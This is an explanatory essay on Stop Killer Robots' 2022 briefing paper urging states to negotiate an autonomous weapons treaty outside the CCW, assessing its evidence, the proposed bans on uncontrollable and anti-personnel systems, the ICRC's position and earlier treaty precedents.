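# Stop Killer Robots' "Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Way Forward"

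## What is "The Way Forward", and what situation was it written for?

*Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Way Forward* is a fourteen-page briefing paper from June 2022 in which the campaign Stop Killer Robots asks governments to start negotiating a treaty on weapons that find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats in Geneva had by then discussed such weapons for eight years without agreeing on any new limits. The campaign puts much of the blame on the Geneva forum, where any one state can block a decision, and urges willing states to negotiate somewhere else.

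### The weapons, the campaign and the forum

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to detect a target and apply force without further human approval. It searches for a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor data, such as a heat shape or a radar signal, that represents a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explained in an August 2021 statement that the user of such a weapon therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Rešlová reprints the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students. By contrast, a drone pilot who watches a video feed and presses a button chooses the target, time and place.

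The definition therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target, and a weapon can meet it with quite crude technology. Israel's Harpy, a design from the 1980s, circles over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar whose emissions it detects. On a loose enough reading, even a landmine qualifies, as the journalist James Vincent pointed out in an article that Rešlová also reprints. A missile that steers itself towards a tank a soldier has already locked onto falls outside the definition, however advanced its electronics.

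Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Seven groups agreed to form it in New York in October 2012, and it launched publicly in London in 2013, according to its own *About Us* and *The story so far*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Several members of its steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, had earlier campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions. States negotiated the treaties on both weapons outside the usual UN forum. The founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", but by 2022 the campaign was asking for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations. It reported 190 member organisations in 68 countries in the paper and now reports more than 300.

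The usual forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its main text contains general provisions, and attached protocols set the rules on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers. A CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally be another protocol. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if no state objects.

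The consensus rule governs the mandate that the parties give a working group, the report that the group sends back, and even the choice of chair. For 2022, the parties appointed the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico as chair through a "written silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects in writing by a deadline (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign, complained that states treat consensus as unanimity, which gives every government a veto (Acheson, *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, 2022).

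### The talks up to June 2022

Discussion at the UN began in April 2013, when Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, issued a report to the Human Rights Council calling for a global moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". He set out the critics' argument that robots could never comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, and that a machine should not have power over life and death even if it could comply. He also gave the defenders' reply that robots should be judged against the conduct of human soldiers, which is "not always a very high standard". Heyns added that if machines could comply better than people, there might even be a duty to use them. In the debate that followed, some twenty states spoke on the subject for the first time, and Pakistan called for a ban.

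Later in 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and 87 states came to the first meeting in 2014. Two more years of informal meetings followed. The 2016 Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states discuss autonomous weapons and report to the treaty's parties. The chair-designate of the CCW cancelled the group's first session, due in August 2017, for lack of money, and the experts met that November instead. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a negotiating mandate, a formal decision that the group should negotiate a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions. According to Stop Killer Robots, most states favoured some kind of binding instrument. The group nevertheless recommended that it continue exploring options.

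Much then depended on the Review Conference of December 2021. In the week before it, the experts finished their report without recommending a mandate. *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, by UNA-UK, the British member of the campaign, attributed this to a small group of states including the UK, the US, India and Russia. The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022. The decision did not tell them to negotiate, and it named no intended instrument and set no deadline for one. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* said that a handful of states had been able to hold up binding restrictions because the talks ran by consensus. It named Russia and the United States, both of which had large plans for such weapons,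 as the most notable of these states.

The campaign immediately concluded that a process outside the CCW was the only remaining way to make substantive progress, and said so in a press release included in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*. *The Way Forward* set out that conclusion at length six months later.

The next session strengthened the campaign's case. Damico opened it on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation refused to let the meeting proceed formally, arguing that sanctions made it harder for experts to travel from Moscow and that this was discrimination. Germany answered that the experts' absence was Russia's own choice. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out, and the UK recalled that Covid rules had kept its own delegates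 away from the December conference, which it had still allowed to go ahead. The argument took up two of the session's five days. States had only ten days for the whole year, so the campaign put the loss at 20 per cent of the time available.

From 9 to 11 March the experts met informally, with the webcast switched off at Russia's insistence. They still discussed three proposals, and on the last afternoon Switzerland read a joint statement by 23 states calling for rules, limits and prohibitions. Acheson is partisan and had only second-hand accounts of the closed days. The official UN report matches her account of the dates and the move to an informal format, but gives no reason for the move.

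The campaign slightly overstated its case about the March session. It wrote that deadlock was "preventing certain meetings from taking place at all", and gave that session as its example in the notes. Russia prevented a formal meeting, but delegates still met and did some work.

In a note, "The Way Forward" counts its "9 years" of discussion from the Heyns report of April 2013. Elsewhere, it refers to nine years of discussions "at the CCW", but talks there began only in 2014. By June 2022 they had run for eight full years, and the group of experts had existed for less than six. The CCW's record is still poor, but its talks had a shorter history than the paper suggests.

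### What kind of document it is

The campaign published the paper shortly before the experts' second session of the year, due in late July. The paper addresses "government leaders and engaged partners" in an encouraging tone. It has three parts, followed by two pages of notes.

In "Why a New Treaty?" the campaign gives six reasons for a treaty. It would be inclusive (open to civil society and technical experts), comprehensive (covering ethics, human rights, policing and borders as well as war), progressive (able to advance while the CCW is stalled), future proof (open to amendment as sensors and software change), legally binding, and robust (applying to development, production and transfer as well as use). The campaign does not distinguish between the reasons for having a treaty and the reasons for negotiating it outside the CCW. The need for binding, adaptable and wide-ranging rules supports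 a treaty, but a new CCW protocol might meet much of that need. The points about inclusiveness and speed are mainly complaints about the CCW. A government could therefore accept all the arguments for binding law and still prefer to negotiate within the CCW.

"A New Treaty is Possible" presents the campaign's evidence that the time had come for a treaty. It cites public and expert support, growing agreement among states on the main policy elements, 70 states on record in favour of new law, and the precedents of earlier disarmament treaties. The last and shortest part, "The Way Forward", names two routes to a treaty, an independent conference or a mandate from the UN General Assembly, and suggests preparatory steps such as regional meetings and joint statements.

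*The Way Forward* aims to persuade governments to start negotiating a treaty, a step that comes before drafting one. It contains no draft articles, and it gives little detail on what a treaty would forbid beyond the phrase "prohibitions and regulations" and the principle of human control. The campaign's other documents describe what it wanted governments to sign. In the same year, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a binding instrument to the CCW experts, and eleven states led by Argentina submitted a complete "Draft Protocol VI".

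### Were such weapons already in use?

As part of its case for urgency, Stop Killer Robots wrote that widespread use of "weapons with autonomous capabilities" was imminent, and that examples from the conflicts of 2021 and 2022 were already coming to light. Note 13 lists three: the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and the Russian KUB-BLA and Turkish Bayraktar TB2 in Ukraine. This note is weak evidence, and the notes as a whole show signs of haste. One dates an opinion survey to December 2022, half a year after the paper came out.

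The Libyan case is the best of the three. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its maker, STM, has advertised on-board machine learning that works against vehicles and people. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, so the paper's "2021" is the date of the report, not of an attack. The panel wrote that retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

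The campaign took this as proof, and Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* announced that the report had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. The panel did not go quite so far. As Vincent observed, it left unclear whether any particular attack took place without a connection to an operator, and it never stated outright that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. He interviewed two specialists who disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous targeting, while Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". Missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to assign the casualties to any one weapon. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous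 strike capability*. The Kargu-2 as advertised fits the campaign's definition in one of its modes, but nobody has established which mode the operators used. Outside observers may never be able to, because, according to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 flying autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

For the KUB-BLA, by contrast, the evidence suggests that a person chose the target. The KUB-BLA is a loitering munition, a small drone that waits in the air and then crashes into its target. In note 13 the campaign cited a *Newsweek* story of May 2022 about a Russian attack on American-made howitzers, apparently the strike on M777 guns that Russia's defence ministry publicised that month. The ministry said that drones and artillery scouts had found the battery's coordinates before the attack, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S.-made M777 Howitzers Destroyed in Russian Drone Strike in Ukraine*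 (2022). An analyst quoted by 19FortyFive said the video showed a KUB-BLA sent against guns that the Russians had already been tracking.

In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen traced the wider claim about this drone to two press releases. One describes image-recognition software for farming and industry and never mentions the KUB-BLA. The other says that an operator enters the target's coordinates by hand or that they come from the "payload targeting image", which could describe an ordinary video feed on which a person clicks. A Russian executive had compared the drone to an Israeli model that works that way. Allen did not rule out a secret upgrade, but he thought it doubtful because the manufacturer liked to boast and had not boasted of one. Stop Killer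 Robots was more careful in its own timeline than in note 13, writing that the drone would count as an autonomous weapon if it attacked a target on the strength of a sensor match without human approval.

The Bayraktar TB2 hardly belongs on the list. It is a much larger, reusable aircraft, described in *Game-changing drones used in Ukraine are straining the relationship* (Prater, 2022) as a laser-guided, bomb-carrying drone. Its crew flies it from the ground and directs its weapons. Judging by its title, the *Forbes* article in the note is about new deliveries of the aircraft to Ukraine. Even the Libya panel, which used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" freely, put such unmanned combat aircraft in a separate category. The TB2 can do some of its own flying, which may be all the campaign meant by "autonomous capabilities", but an autopilot does not select targets, and the campaign's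 definition does not count a weapon on autopilot as an autonomous weapon.

That loose phrase lets the paper group the three examples together. Oddly, the campaign had better evidence available. The Harpy meets the campaign's definition without guesswork about modes or upgrades, and the ICRC had told the CCW experts in August 2021 that militaries already used autonomous weapons, mostly against certain military objects, for short periods and away from civilians. The ICRC worried that militaries wanted to use them against more kinds of target, for longer, over larger areas and in cities, with less human supervision. This argument is less dramatic than the Libya example, but it supports the paper's call for early action at least as well and does not depend on what one drone did near Tripoli.

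Later reports from Ukraine come closer to what note 13 was meant to show. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both armies had struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia had let its AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting.

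## What kind of treaty does the campaign want?

*The Way Forward* comes closest to describing its "prohibitions and regulations" when it claims that states already broadly agree on the need for human control and for "temporal, spatial and target profile limitations" to secure it. A treaty with these limits would restrict how long a weapon may run, how large an area it may cover and which target profiles it may use.

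The campaign is more definite about what the treaty should cover. Because the rules would apply throughout a weapon's life, they would guide engineers and vendors as well as soldiers, and states would report regularly on their systems. The paper gives little evidence for extending the treaty to policing and border control. Apart from one article by Heyns on police use of autonomous weapons, the notes cite sources on surveillance towers, facial recognition and crime prediction, none of which applies force.

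Two of the campaign's usual demands are hard to find in the paper. The term "positive obligations", which the campaign normally uses for the regulations half of the treaty, appears only in an endnote about Swiss policy. The paper also doesn't specify a ban on weapons that target people, and only raises the question of whether machines should process and kill people as "data points". The campaign had already called such weapons unacceptable in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020).

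The campaign does not explain the omission. It may have wanted to win the support of as many states as possible, because governments that agreed on "prohibitions and regulations" did not all want to prohibit the same things. According to *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, an informal Group of 10 that included Argentina and the Philippines asked in September 2021 for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Brazil, Chile and Mexico instead wanted to ban systems that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control or are too complex for a person to explain.

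### The fuller design

The campaign had already published much of the missing detail in its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (July 2021) and *Stopping Killer Robots*, a guide for policymakers (November 2021). An undated policy position on its website has the same structure.

The campaign wants a treaty that would apply to every autonomous weapon, however old or simple. Most of these weapons would stay legal, but their users would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would also ban two groups of weapons and set positive obligations for the rest.

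One ban covers systems that do not allow meaningful human control. In its guide, Stop Killer Robots gives two examples: weapons whose location or running time nobody can limit, and weapons whose user cannot predict or understand what will trigger them. In its policy position, it adds weapons that could change their own area, duration or type of target during an operation without human approval.

The other ban covers systems that target people. Stop Killer Robots defines these as weapons whose target profiles use a certain weight, heat shape, movement or biometric reading to identify a human being. This ban would apply even if the user had full control of the weapon.

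The campaign's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) gives the fullest account of meaningful human control. A person must be able to make a moral and legal judgement about an attack's effects, and must be responsible for them. The user therefore needs a working understanding of the system and of how it will behave where it operates. The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit it in time and space. Afterwards, the user should be able to explain what happened.

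These requirements depend on one another. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon can only work out what it might hit. To do so, they need to understand how the weapon works, including which signals will set it off, and know what else in the area gives off the same signals. Limits on area and time keep that knowledge accurate until the weapon stops.

An invented example shows how much the limits matter. Suppose a weapon attacks army lorries, and its sensors cannot tell some civilian lorries apart from them. One of these civilian lorries appears in each square kilometre about once every ten hours. If the weapon searches two square kilometres for half an hour, the user should expect 0.1 such lorries, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of the weapon meeting any. If it searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, the user should expect about 90.

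The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from existing law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area, while it is active. The commander can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

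The campaign does not say how much understanding is "sufficient", or how many hours or square kilometres are too many. A single limit would make little sense, since nine hours over open sea is very different from nine hours over a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, reject a uniform level of control for all weapons and uses, and propose a higher level as the default. The campaign's standard can also vary with the circumstances, but it has no default, so governments would have a lot of room to decide that their own weapons meet it.

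Verification is also a problem. In its 2024 submission, Stop Killer Robots proposes prohibiting systems that fail its requirements because of their technical make-up or their "environment of use". The same munition might then be legal at sea and illegal in a town. An inspector can count landmines in a depot, but couldn't tell from looking at a munition there where an army planned to use it.

### Three weapons under the rules

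The three cases below apply the campaign's rules to particular weapons. They are an illustration and do not come from the campaign.

A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would be legal but regulated. It responds to small, fast objects heading for the ship, it covers only the surrounding air and sea, and the crew can switch it off. According to the ICRC, militaries have used such supervised defensive systems for years. The gun could become illegal in a busy harbour if its target profile were loose enough to match a light aircraft, because the crew could no longer predict what would set it off. Supervision would also be of little use if the crew had no time to intervene. The ICRC (2019) notes that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision and deactivation.

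A munition that searches a wide area for radars is harder to classify. Its target profile does not describe people, and a military radar is a fairly clear target. The campaign would regulate the munition if the user can set the search area and running time and knows which radars operate there. It would ban the munition if it can extend its own search or switch to a new type of target without approval. A user might also set limits so wide that nobody knows which civilian radars are inside them. The campaign's rules would forbid that use. Whether they would also forbid the weapon depends on whether it can work within narrower limits.

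The ban on targeting people covers a sentry gun that fires at human heat shapes, even if its field of fire is fenced off. Yet it may be the easiest of these weapons to control, since it stays in one place, covers a known strip of ground and responds to a simple signal. A government could plausibly argue that the gun was legal under a treaty that required only human control, which is as far as *The Way Forward* goes. If a guard had to approve each shot, the treaty would not cover the gun, because a person would choose the target and when to fire.

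The ban on targeting people would therefore cover weapons that a control requirement would miss, but it would not cover the radar munition. In *Targeting people* (2019), the British disarmament group Article 36 supported the ban but stressed that it would not be sufficient by itself.

### Is existing law enough?

Several military powers think such a treaty is unnecessary. In September 2021 the United States told the CCW experts that existing humanitarian law, with effective national measures to implement it, was "sufficient to address the challenges". According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC, India and Russia also argued that existing law was enough.

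There is a good case for this view, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. It already forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons against their legal obligations. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, argues that a system is already unlawful if it is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. A treaty banning such systems would largely repeat existing law.

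In *The Way Forward*, Stop Killer Robots argues that binding rules would standardise weapon reviews around the world and make them more transparent. It also expects a treaty to be more durable than a code of conduct or political declaration while technology and international security are unstable.

The point about reviews is strong because a review compares a weapon with the law, so two governments that read the law differently can review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite results. Human Rights Watch and IHRC treat the disagreement among states as itself evidence that the law needs clarifying. They quote an ICRC warning that some states may develop and use autonomous weapons that others consider unlawful.

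However, a treaty would standardise reviews only among the states that joined it. The United States and India have never joined Additional Protocol I and would probably stay out of a new treaty they consider unnecessary. The campaign expects a treaty to change norms even in states that resist joining at first. That may happen, but it is a much weaker promise than standardised reviews.

In 2021, Portugal proposed a non-binding compendium of the existing law on autonomous weapons as a compromise, modelled on a similar document about private military companies. Portugal said the compendium would not rule out a treaty. Russia, India, Australia and the United States took up the idea. Austria objected that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the exercise a "distraction".

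A compendium might reduce the confusion, but it could not add new rules. Stop Killer Robots (2020) explained that its treaty would cover development and production as well as use, and law enforcement as well as war. The ban on targeting people would also be new, at least as a categorical rule. States that oppose a treaty are therefore rejecting both new restrictions and a restatement of old ones, and clearer drafting would not settle that disagreement.

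### Should a treaty ban weapons that target people?

The campaign argues for this ban mainly on grounds of dignity. A weapon that fires because sensor readings match a template turns a person into data, and Stop Killer Robots considers that unacceptable whether the person is a civilian or a soldier. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), it adds that no machine can recognise a human being as human or understand what it means to end a life, and concludes that only humans can justifiably decide to kill.

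One objection is that soldiers are lawful targets. An artillery crew may kill them from many kilometres away without seeing them, and it is not clear that this respects their dignity any more than an autonomous weapon would. Machines might also make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted people, a possibility Heyns raised in 2013. If such machines existed, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

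Stop Killer Robots answers that the law never makes people targets as a type, and that an attacker may target them only case by case and in context. It argues that claiming a machine can make this judgement undermines the law. The ICRC gives examples of the difficulty. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and this can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. Soldiers may attack civilians while they are stealing weapons from a base to help the enemy, but not if they are common thieves.

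The campaign also rejects the suggestion that armies could use these weapons only where there are no civilians. It doubts that armies could reliably keep civilians out, and it objects that civilians would have to take on the burden of avoiding harm. If weapons instead used people's characteristics to distinguish fighters from civilians, the campaign expects that they would misidentify people more often in groups that already suffer discrimination.

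These are good reasons to distrust any anti-personnel system that an army could build soon, but the reasons depend partly on what machines can do. Stop Killer Robots says that such systems will probably struggle to tell fighters from civilians "at least in the near future". If they improved, the campaign would still object that they could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a changing situation. Beyond that, it would have to rely on the dignity argument. That argument does not depend on error rates, so anyone who relies on it has to defend the ban even if machines would kill fewer civilians. Neither the advisory note nor the 2025 brief addresses that trade-off.

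The treatment of vehicles is another difficulty. Stop Killer Robots would not necessarily ban an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks, because the target profile describes a vehicle rather than a person. But the crew would still die as a result of sensor processing, as a soldier on foot would. The legal argument explains the distinction better than the dignity argument does, because a tank remains a military target from one minute to the next, while a soldier may not. Even so, a crew trying to surrender from inside a tank would have little protection.

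The case for the ban is much easier to make outside war. Police have no equivalent of the enemy combatant, whom soldiers may kill because of his status. Stop Killer Robots points out that human rights law permits killing only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A weapon cannot determine whether any of these conditions is met from the shape of a person's body heat.

### How the Red Cross position compares

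On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended a treaty with a very similar structure. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against people, and regulate the rest. According to the ICRC's text of his speech, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said that new rules should clarify and supplement existing law.

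The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable systems overlaps heavily with the campaign's ban on uncontrollable ones, but the tests differ slightly. If a weapon behaved predictably but nobody could limit how long it ran, the campaign would ban it for that reason alone, while the ICRC might deal with it through its limits on duration.

The ICRC is stricter and more specific than the campaign about weapons that stay legal. It suggests confining them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to situations where no civilians are present. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, and in 2026 it added self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary to these limits. The campaign's rules might let an army send a radar-hunting munition over an inhabited region if the user understood the weapon and the region well, but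 the ICRC's would not. The ICRC would also rule out autonomous attacks on civilian lorries that an army had borrowed, because a lorry is a lawful target only while the army is using it.

The ICRC's 2026 paper is narrower in that it leaves out policing. It sets ethics aside and argues for the ban on targeting people on the basis of humanitarian law alone. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which anti-personnel systems would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that using swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids. This gives governments unpersuaded by the dignity argument a separate reason to support the ban. But the argument rests on risk, so a government that trusted its own technology could reject it.

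JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president again called for both bans in August 2026. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, urges states to "revisit" a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

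## Why negotiate outside the CCW, and would it work?

A CCW protocol could contain both of these bans, at least for use in war. In *The Way Forward*, Stop Killer Robots argues that states will never agree on one, because the consensus rule gives every state a veto and certain states use it to prevent progress. The campaign describes their resistance as "now deeply entrenched" and concludes that governments that want a treaty need a process "open to all states but blockable by none". It believes the conditions for starting such a process already exist.

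The second step conflates Russia's conduct with that of the United States. Russia halted the formal talks in March 2022 over its experts' travel, an issue unrelated to the merits of a treaty. The United States opposed a binding protocol because it thought existing law was enough, and a consensus rule exists to protect that sort of disagreement. The campaign's phrase "abuse of procedural rules" describes Russia's conduct much better than the American position.

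"The Way Forward" could have made the stronger argument that a state doesn't need a veto to stay free of a treaty, because it can decline to join. Even inside the CCW, a protocol binds only the parties that accept it. In late 2022 the convention had 126 parties and its protocols had between 96 and 119 each, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). A state that blocks negotiations is therefore stopping other states from making rules for themselves, even though its own legal freedom is not at stake. It may still fear the political pressure that a new norm would bring.

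Human Rights Watch published that report in November 2022 with Harvard's human rights clinic. Human Rights Watch is a leading member of the campaign, so it is hardly an independent judge, but the report develops the case much further than the briefing paper does. It blames the CCW's failure on the consensus rule, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines, and threats to the participation of outside groups. At the July 2022 session, for instance, Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation that was commenting on the draft report, and the chair had to rule that it could continue.

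Some diplomats worried privately that a rival process would look like bad faith towards the CCW. The report responds that the CCW's parties agreed in 2019 that the convention offered "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. That reply is rather lawyerly, and the better one is that a new process would not stop anyone from continuing to work in Geneva.

Neither document considers changing the CCW's own decision rule. The CCW decides by consensus out of custom, and the convention does not strictly require it, so the parties could in theory vote. Voting would keep the talks in a forum that the major military powers already attend. But any state that valued its veto would fight an attempt to remove it, and might leave if it lost. The campaign probably didn't miss much by ignoring this option, though a brief discussion of it would have been useful.

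### The two routes

One option is an independent process, in which a state or small group of states hosts a conference for governments that already want a treaty. The participants declare that they intend to negotiate, then hold further meetings to draft and adopt the text. States made the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions this way.

The alternative is a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Supporters propose a resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, which decides by vote. If the resolution passes there and in the full Assembly, the UN convenes the negotiations. Stop Killer Robots cites the Arms Trade Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as examples of treaties negotiated this way.

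The campaign does not choose between an independent process and one through the General Assembly, although they have different strengths. The organisers of an independent process can set a condition for full participation. To take full part in the final landmine negotiations, states had to sign a declaration committing them to conclude a ban by the end of 1997. Those that refused could observe but not vote, so the talks were "open to all states" only in a limited sense. The General Assembly can set a goal by resolution, but it can't stop states that oppose the goal from voting.

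An independent process also gives campaigners more access. Human Rights Watch says civil society had almost the same status as states in the cluster munition talks, except that it could not propose formal treaty language or adopt the text. In the nuclear ban negotiations, by contrast, states finished the text in closed meetings that excluded campaigners and the ICRC. But the host of an independent process has to find money and staff. Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend the cluster munition talks, with help from the UN Development Programme.

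Past treaties give little reason to worry, as some states do, that a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. In late 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with the CCW's 126, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for both independently negotiated treaties.

### Are the ingredients in place?

Stop Killer Robots lists four "core ingredients" for starting negotiations: international support, existing policy coherence, political commitment and proven precedent.

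The campaign relies on two surveys to claim that more than three in five people worldwide "support prohibitions on autonomous weapons systems". In the first, in December 2018, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons. In the second, which the main text dates to 2020, 62 per cent of respondents across 28 countries opposed it.

Both surveys measured opposition to use, and the campaign treated this as support for prohibitions. The two often go together, but a person could dislike the weapons and still doubt that a treaty would restrain an enemy. The surveys, as the campaign reports them, also didn't offer a choice between a treaty without the major powers and no treaty at all, which is closer to the choice governments faced. The campaign also cites the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC, thousands of technology experts, more than 160 faith organisations and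 leaders, and a group of veterans. These endorsements help make a treaty respectable, but they don't supply a host for negotiations or a majority in the First Committee, and the paper quotes none of the endorsers as wanting to leave the CCW.

The claim of policy coherence is true in general terms, but states still disagreed about what to prohibit, as they had in 2021. In 2022, one group of eight states wanted to ban weapons that would violate humanitarian law or were designed for use without meaningful human control. Seven European states wanted to ban weapons that completely lacked human control and regulate the rest. Many weapons might fall between those two tests. Another difference, recorded in the campaign's own notes, is that a proposal by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US left out human rights law.

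Stop Killer Robots replies that states can best settle the "remaining divergences" by negotiating. This is reasonable, since negotiations exist to settle differences. But agreement that there should be some prohibitions is weak evidence that states would accept a ban on weapons that target people, which make up half of what the campaign wants to prohibit.

The paper's case that political commitment exists rests mostly on its count of 70 states. According to a note, the campaign counted every state that had called at the CCW for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, whether in a national statement or as part of a group. It left out states that were not parties to the CCW, so the total may understate worldwide support. But joining a group statement takes much less effort than announcing a national policy. The main text also stretches the figure by describing the same 70 states as having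 called for law with "both prohibitions and regulations", a more specific demand than the one in the note.

A government can also support a treaty without wanting to negotiate it outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch cites a December 2021 statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, as evidence of support for binding law. In that statement, the movement asked for an instrument "under the Convention", meaning the CCW. Some of its members might have joined talks in another forum, but they had not said so.

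The 23 states whose joint statement of March 2022 expressed deep disappointment at the lack of progress look more like the start of a coalition. They included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, five of the six states in the core group for the cluster munition treaty. Yet in April they submitted the statement to the CCW as a working paper, which suggests that they had not given up on that forum. Canada, which had launched the landmine process, and Norway, which had launched the cluster munition process, did not join the statement. Norway's government had promised initiatives on regulation, but Canada had joined the American-led proposal for non-binding principles. In June 2022 many governments sympathised with the campaign, but none was an obvious host for negotiations outside the CCW.

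### Four earlier treaties

The last ingredient, precedent, is the most persuasive. The table compares the four treaties that the campaign offers as models for the two routes.

| Treaty | Forum | From launch to adoption | How states decided | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Independent | October 1996 to September 1997 | Two-thirds vote available but never used | China, India, Russia, US |
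| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Independent | February 2007 to May 2008 | Two-thirds vote available but never used | China, India, Russia, US |
| Arms Trade Treaty | General Assembly | December 2006 to April 2013 | Consensus failed, then the Assembly voted 154 to 3 | India, Russia, US (signed but never ratified) |
| Nuclear ban treaty | General Assembly | December 2016 to July 2017 | Two-thirds vote, with one state against and one abstaining | All nuclear-armed states |

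Three of the four treaty processes took between seven and 15 months. Two of those three followed failures in the CCW similar to the one over autonomous weapons. In 1996 the CCW's parties amended their landmine protocol without banning the weapon, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, soon challenged other governments to return to Ottawa the next year and sign a ban. In 2006 several states blocked talks on a cluster munition protocol, and Norway announced its own treaty process on the last day of the conference.

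The size of the group is also encouraging for the campaign. Its 70 states compare with 75 that came to the first Ottawa conference and 46 that endorsed the declaration opening the cluster munition process. But the earlier groups had committed to banning a particular weapon and to negotiating the ban without delay, and the 70 had not yet made a comparable commitment.

The option to vote seems to have mattered less than the campaign's emphasis on blocking suggests. States never used the voting rule in either independent process. Human Rights Watch thinks the prospect of a vote encouraged compromise, which is plausible, but the entry declarations had already kept out the states most likely to object. The nuclear ban is the clearest case in which voting was necessary, because under a consensus rule the Netherlands' objection alone would have stopped it.

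The Arms Trade Treaty is an awkward precedent for negotiating through the General Assembly, because the Assembly told the negotiating conference to work by consensus, a condition the United States had set for its support. The conference failed in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time, and again in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Supporters then took the text back to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. Going through the Assembly therefore does not remove the veto unless the mandate provides for voting, but it does let supporters bring a blocked text back to the Assembly for adoption.

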